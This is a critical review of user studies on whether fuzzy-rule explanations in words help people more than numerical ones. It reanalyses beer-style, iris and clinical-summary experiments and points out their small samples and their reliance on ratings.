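Researchers who build fuzzy classifiers often assume that people find words easier than numerical limits. *Fuzzy Rule Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), for example, calls the benefits of linguistic terms "straightforward". Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues are less sure and write that people outside the fuzzy community may prefer crisp sets.

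There does not seem to be a published experiment that directly tests whether people predict the right class more often when rules use fuzzy terms or numbers. Such an experiment would give two groups the same beers and the same rules, but one group would read "the colour is amber" and the other "the colour is between 9.25 and 18.6". The existing studies compare words with numbers in other ways, compare two versions of a fuzzy explanation, or ask people for their opinion. Many of their participants were computer science researchers, who are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people.

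### Counterfactuals in words and in numbers

Stepin and colleagues ran two surveys on counterfactual explanations of beer styles. They used their older and newer methods for describing the change in words, along with their genetic search, which gives a direction and an exact number. One of the beers was a Belgian Strong Ale with a colour of 28, a bitterness of 38 and a strength of 9.1 per cent. The three methods gave different accounts of what would make it a stout:

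| Method | Change that would make the beer a stout | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Words, older method | black colour | 0.19 |
| Words, newer method | low or low-medium bitterness, black colour, and standard, high or very high strength | 0.68 |
| Numbers | darker colour (30.5) and lower strength (7.8 per cent) | 0.38 |

The last column is a measure that Stepin and colleagues propose for how complex an explanation will seem to a reader:

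complexity = ½ × (length in characters / 150) + ½ × (share of each attribute's terms that the sentence uses, averaged over all attributes)

Lengths above 150 characters count as 150. The older method's sentence has 46 characters and uses one of the five colour terms and none of the terms for bitterness or strength. Its complexity is therefore ½ × 46/150 + ½ × (1/5 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.19. The numerical method's terms are directions such as "darker" and "slightly darker".

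In the first survey, 18 people rated all three explanations for each of five beers on a scale from 1 to 7. Twelve of them worked on explainable AI and nine on fuzzy logic, and some worked on both. The second survey had 60 participants, 20 for each method, who rated explanations of the same beers from 1 to 5.

| | Words, older method | Words, newer method | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average complexity | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
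| **First survey (1 to 7)** | | | |
| Informative | 4.64 | 5.09 | 4.94 |
| Trustworthy | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| Accurate | 4.56 | 4.51 | 5.02 |
| Relevant | 4.76 | 4.21 | 5.10 |
| Readable | 5.70 | 4.21 | 5.67 |
| **Second survey (1 to 5)** | | | |
| Trustworthy | 3.38 | 3.12 | 3.35 |
| Satisfying | 3.10 | 2.86 | 3.22 |

These ratings don't support the idea that words are easier to read than numbers. The numerical explanations were about as readable as the short ones in words, and participants in the first survey gave the numerical ones slightly higher scores for everything else. The largest gap, 1.5 points in readability, was between the two methods that use words. Length apparently mattered more than whether an explanation contained numbers. Stepin and colleagues report no statistical tests of the differences between methods, so the small differences may be due to chance.

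The numerical explanations also contain words such as "darker", which a reader can understand without knowing what a colour of 30.5 looks like. This may be part of their appeal. The surveys therefore compared a named target value ("black") with a direction and a number together, and did not include a number or a direction on its own.

Across the 15 explanations, those with higher complexity scores seemed more informative (a rank correlation of 0.55) but less relevant (−0.69) and much less readable (−0.87). Stepin and colleagues suggest that designers could shorten surveys by calculating the measure instead of asking people about these qualities. That seems reasonable for readability, though a measure based on length would be expected to predict it. The measure cannot replace questions about trust, since neither survey showed a clear correlation between complexity and trust over all five beers.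 In the first survey, people trusted complex explanations less for the two beers from the styles the classifier most often confused, IPA and Barleywine. But that correlation is based on six explanations, and the second survey did not confirm it.

### A counterfactual that changes nothing

One of the five beers was a Pilsner with a colour of 5 and a bitterness of 34. According to the newer word method, it would be a lager if its bitterness were low, low-medium or medium-high and its colour were straw or amber. In the experts' terms from the same study, straw covers colours from 3 to 7.5, and medium-high covers bitterness from 32.5 to 47.5. The beer already meets both conditions, so the explanation describes no change.

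The genetic search found that a slightly darker colour of 6.5 would make the beer a lager. That colour still counts as straw, so the five colour words could not express the change. The explanation presumably became empty when the program translated FURIA's numerical ranges into words.

The participants in the first survey do not seem to have noticed the problem. They rated the empty explanation 4.33 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.11 for the older word method and 4.17 for the numbers, and found it the most informative. These margins are tiny, and in the second survey the same explanation came last for both trust and satisfaction. Still, a panel of mostly specialists did not clearly mark down a counterfactual that was false by the study's own definitions.

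The accuracy ratings are hard to interpret because participants saw a plot of the beer's three measurements but could not change a value and run the classifier again, so they were rating how accurate an explanation seemed. To avoid misleading explanations, Stepin and colleagues also left out every beer that the classifier had got wrong, so the surveys cannot show whether a fluent sentence makes people trust a wrong output.

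### Finding the classifier's mistakes

Fernández and colleagues included wrong classifications in their study. They recruited 26 people through the mailing lists of fuzzy systems societies and asked them to judge the output of their fuzzy tree for beer styles. All the participants had postgraduate degrees, and 20 had doctorates. Half saw an ordinary explanation, and the other half also saw sentences about which of the beer's properties are usual or unusual for its style.

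Each participant judged the tree's classifications of four beers, two correct and two incorrect. In each pair, one decision was clear and the other was close. Every task showed what is typical of each of the eight styles and a picture of the tree that highlighted the branches the beer had followed and their membership degrees. Only the explanation differed between groups. Participants then said whether they thought the classification was correct, incorrect or doubtful.

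The column headed "Correct" in the published results is easy to misread. It gives the share of people who called the classification correct, whether or not it was, so for the two mistakes a high figure means that many people accepted a wrong classification. The next table converts the shares into numbers of people, out of 13 in each group.

| The tree's decision | Explanation | Said "correct" | Said "doubtful" | Said "incorrect" | Time (seconds) |
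|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | with context | 12 | 1 | 0 | 84 |
| | ordinary | 13 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Right, close | with context | 8 | 3 | 2 | 66 |
| | ordinary | 7 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| Wrong, clear | with context | 8 | 3 | 2 | 71 |
| | ordinary | 8 | 4 | 1 | 66 |
| Wrong, close | with context | 8 | 2 | 3 | 82 |
| | ordinary | 8 | 4 | 1 | 29 |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that the added context helps people detect errors, but they report no significance test. With context, one more person spotted the clear mistake and two more spotted the close one. Four people spotted the close mistake, three with context and one without. If context had made no difference, three or more of the four would have been in the group with context by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

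The context did not reduce the number of people who accepted a mistake, either. In both groups, eight out of 13 people called each wrong classification correct. The groups differed only in the remaining answers, where people given context said "incorrect" more often and "doubtful" less often. That could be a benefit, since a firm objection is more useful than a doubt, but a larger study would have to confirm it. Both groups recognised right classifications equally well, with 20 correct judgments out of 26 each.

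Fernández and colleagues expected the context to make people faster, but it made them slower on all four beers. On the close mistake, the group with context took almost three times as long. If that group's small advantage there is real, it may come from the extra time.

Even with the tree in front of them, 62 per cent of these specialists accepted each mistake. Some errors may be impossible to see from an explanation. If a beer has the colour, bitterness and strength of a typical IPA but belongs to another style, the rules will fit it well and the explanation will sound right. The added sentences share this weakness because the program works out what is usual from the tree's own rules, so they may reassure the reader that a misclassified beer is typical of the wrong style.

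Seventeen of the 26 participants nevertheless agreed that the information was useful for the task, and three disagreed. The study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the sentences helped people more than the picture of the tree alone would have.

### Fewer rules or a clearer structure

Most measures of interpretability count rules, on the assumption that fewer are better. In *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019) examined this assumption with 25 practitioners at a fuzzy systems conference in Naples. They gave the participants printed cards showing three designs for classifying iris flowers and asked them to rank the designs by interpretability. They used rankings because an earlier study had found that people are more confident when they rank systems than when they score them.

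All three designs use the same four measurements of a flower. The flat design is a full grid, with 2⁴ = 16 rules for two terms per measurement and 3⁴ = 81 for three. The other two designs are hierarchical and split the task into three rule bases with two inputs each. In the parallel version, two rule bases each combine two measurements, and the third combines their results. In the serial version, each rule base passes its result to the next, which adds another measurement. Both hierarchical versions need 3 × 2² = 12 rules for two terms per input and 3 × 3² = 27 for three.

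| Design | Rules (two terms) | Ranked most interpretable | Rules (three terms) | Ranked most interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 16 | 5 people | 81 | 5 people |
| Parallel | 12 | 19 people | 27 | 18 people |
| Serial | 12 | 2 people | 27 | 4 people |

The totals exceed 25 because some people apparently ranked two designs equally.

The parallel and serial designs have the same number of rules and the same rule length, yet the practitioners strongly preferred the parallel one. With three terms, the flat design had three times as many rules as the serial one but was ranked first about as often. It was also ranked last more often (15 times, compared with 10 for the serial design). The arrangement of the rules clearly influenced these rankings, and a measure that only counts rules would miss it.

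Hüllermeier warned that rule bases divided into stages may be even harder to interpret than flat ones. The practitioners disagreed with him about the parallel design, but their opinion of the serial one was closer to his. However, they ranked the designs by looking at cards and did not have to work out a flower's class. Doing that would require them to understand what the intermediate results mean, which might change their ranking.

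Razak and colleagues also asked participants how complex each system would be to design. People who found the flat system more interpretable tended to think it less complex to design, with correlations of 0.42 for two terms and 0.41 for three. For the hierarchical systems, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.32 and were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a less complex design is not always more interpretable. But with only 25 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

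*Toward a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, a later paper by the same researchers, uses practitioners' opinions to develop an interpretability index for these systems. The index therefore reflects what people who design fuzzy systems find interpretable, which may differ from what a doctor or a loan applicant finds interpretable.

### Explanations and summaries as text

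Fuzzy rules are not ordinary prose, and some researchers have asked whether people understand decisions better when they also get a written explanation. Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, tested this in a web survey about a fuzzy classifier for leaves and reported that the text made decisions easier to understand. An expert wrote the text by hand, following guidelines for programs that generate language, so the survey supports using well-written explanations, but a program may not write them as well.

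Baaj and Poli (2019), in *Natural Language Generation of Explanations of Fuzzy Inference Decisions*, evaluated explanations generated by a program. According to Stepin and colleagues, people found them fairly satisfactory and convincing, but too repetitive for a general audience. Text can easily become repetitive when a program fills the same template for every rule.

*How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which psychiatrists assessed a program's interpretations of acoustic data used to monitor patients with bipolar disorder or depression. The program described the data in linguistic summaries and in fuzzy association rules, which state that certain properties tend to occur together. Of the respondents, 75 per cent agreed that the interpretations addressed important aspects of the clinical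 problem, and 91.7 per cent agreed that additional interpretations would help psychiatrists in daily care. They were more critical of the clarity of the interpretations and how well the evidence supported them.

The percentages would fit a group of only 12 people, with nine agreeing with one statement and 11 with the other. The most favourable answer also concerns the idea of having interpretations, while the criticism concerns the sentences that respondents actually read. Some of the difficulty may come from the form of a summary, which leaves out detail to be short. A psychiatrist who read the made-up summary "in most recent recordings, the patient's voice was quiet" might reasonably want to know how many recordings there were, how quiet the voice was, and whether this was unusual for the patient.

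People can like a text without understanding more from it. *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (Forrest, Sripada and colleagues, 2018) compared LIME's usual output with a version rewritten as text. Participants rated the text higher, but the results of comprehension tests were less clear-cut. Although LIME is not a fuzzy method, the distinction between liking and understanding also matters for fuzzy explanations, because most of the evidence in their favour consists of ratings, which don't measure how much people learned.

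Words may help some readers much more than others. Wilbik (2023), in *Towards Explainable Linguistic Summaries*, points to experiments in which some people made better decisions from text than from numbers or figures, and connects this with research on numeracy. If the benefit is greatest for people who struggle with numbers, the surveys on beer styles were unlikely to find it, because nearly all the respondents had a university degree and most had a doctorate. Stepin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to the kind of people they surveyed, and plan to include lay users in future.

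### What readers take the words to mean

How a reader understands an explanation in words also depends on what they think the words cover. Psychologists have long observed that people attach quite different percentages to words such as "likely", and Navarro and colleagues found similar disagreement about phrases for physical difficulty. Even a simple word like "hot" means different things to different people, so Balazs and Koczy interviewed users about it before building its fuzzy sets, as Razak and colleagues mention.

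The surveys on beer styles had no question about what range participants took "black" or "high" to cover. A person could therefore give an explanation the highest readability score while picturing a beer that didn't fit the classifier's definitions of those terms.

How much harm this misunderstanding does depends on its direction. In the Belgian Strong Ale example, the genetic search found a stout with a colour of 30.5, which is black under Stepin and colleagues' definition but still mostly brown under Fernández and colleagues'. If the classifier used Stepin's definition and the brewer used Fernández's, the brewer would make the beer darker than necessary, which does no harm if the brewer only wants a stout. If the definitions were swapped, the brewer might stop at 31, believing the beer was black, while the classifier still treated it as mostly brown.

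Quantifiers carry the same risk. A program might use "most" for 30 per cent or more, while a doctor reads it as at least 70 per cent. If the program then reports that most of the warning signs for a disease are present, the doctor may overestimate how many the patient has. Printing the count beside the word, as in "most of the warning signs (five of nine)", would prevent this misunderstanding, but it would also bring back some of the numbers that the word was supposed to replace.
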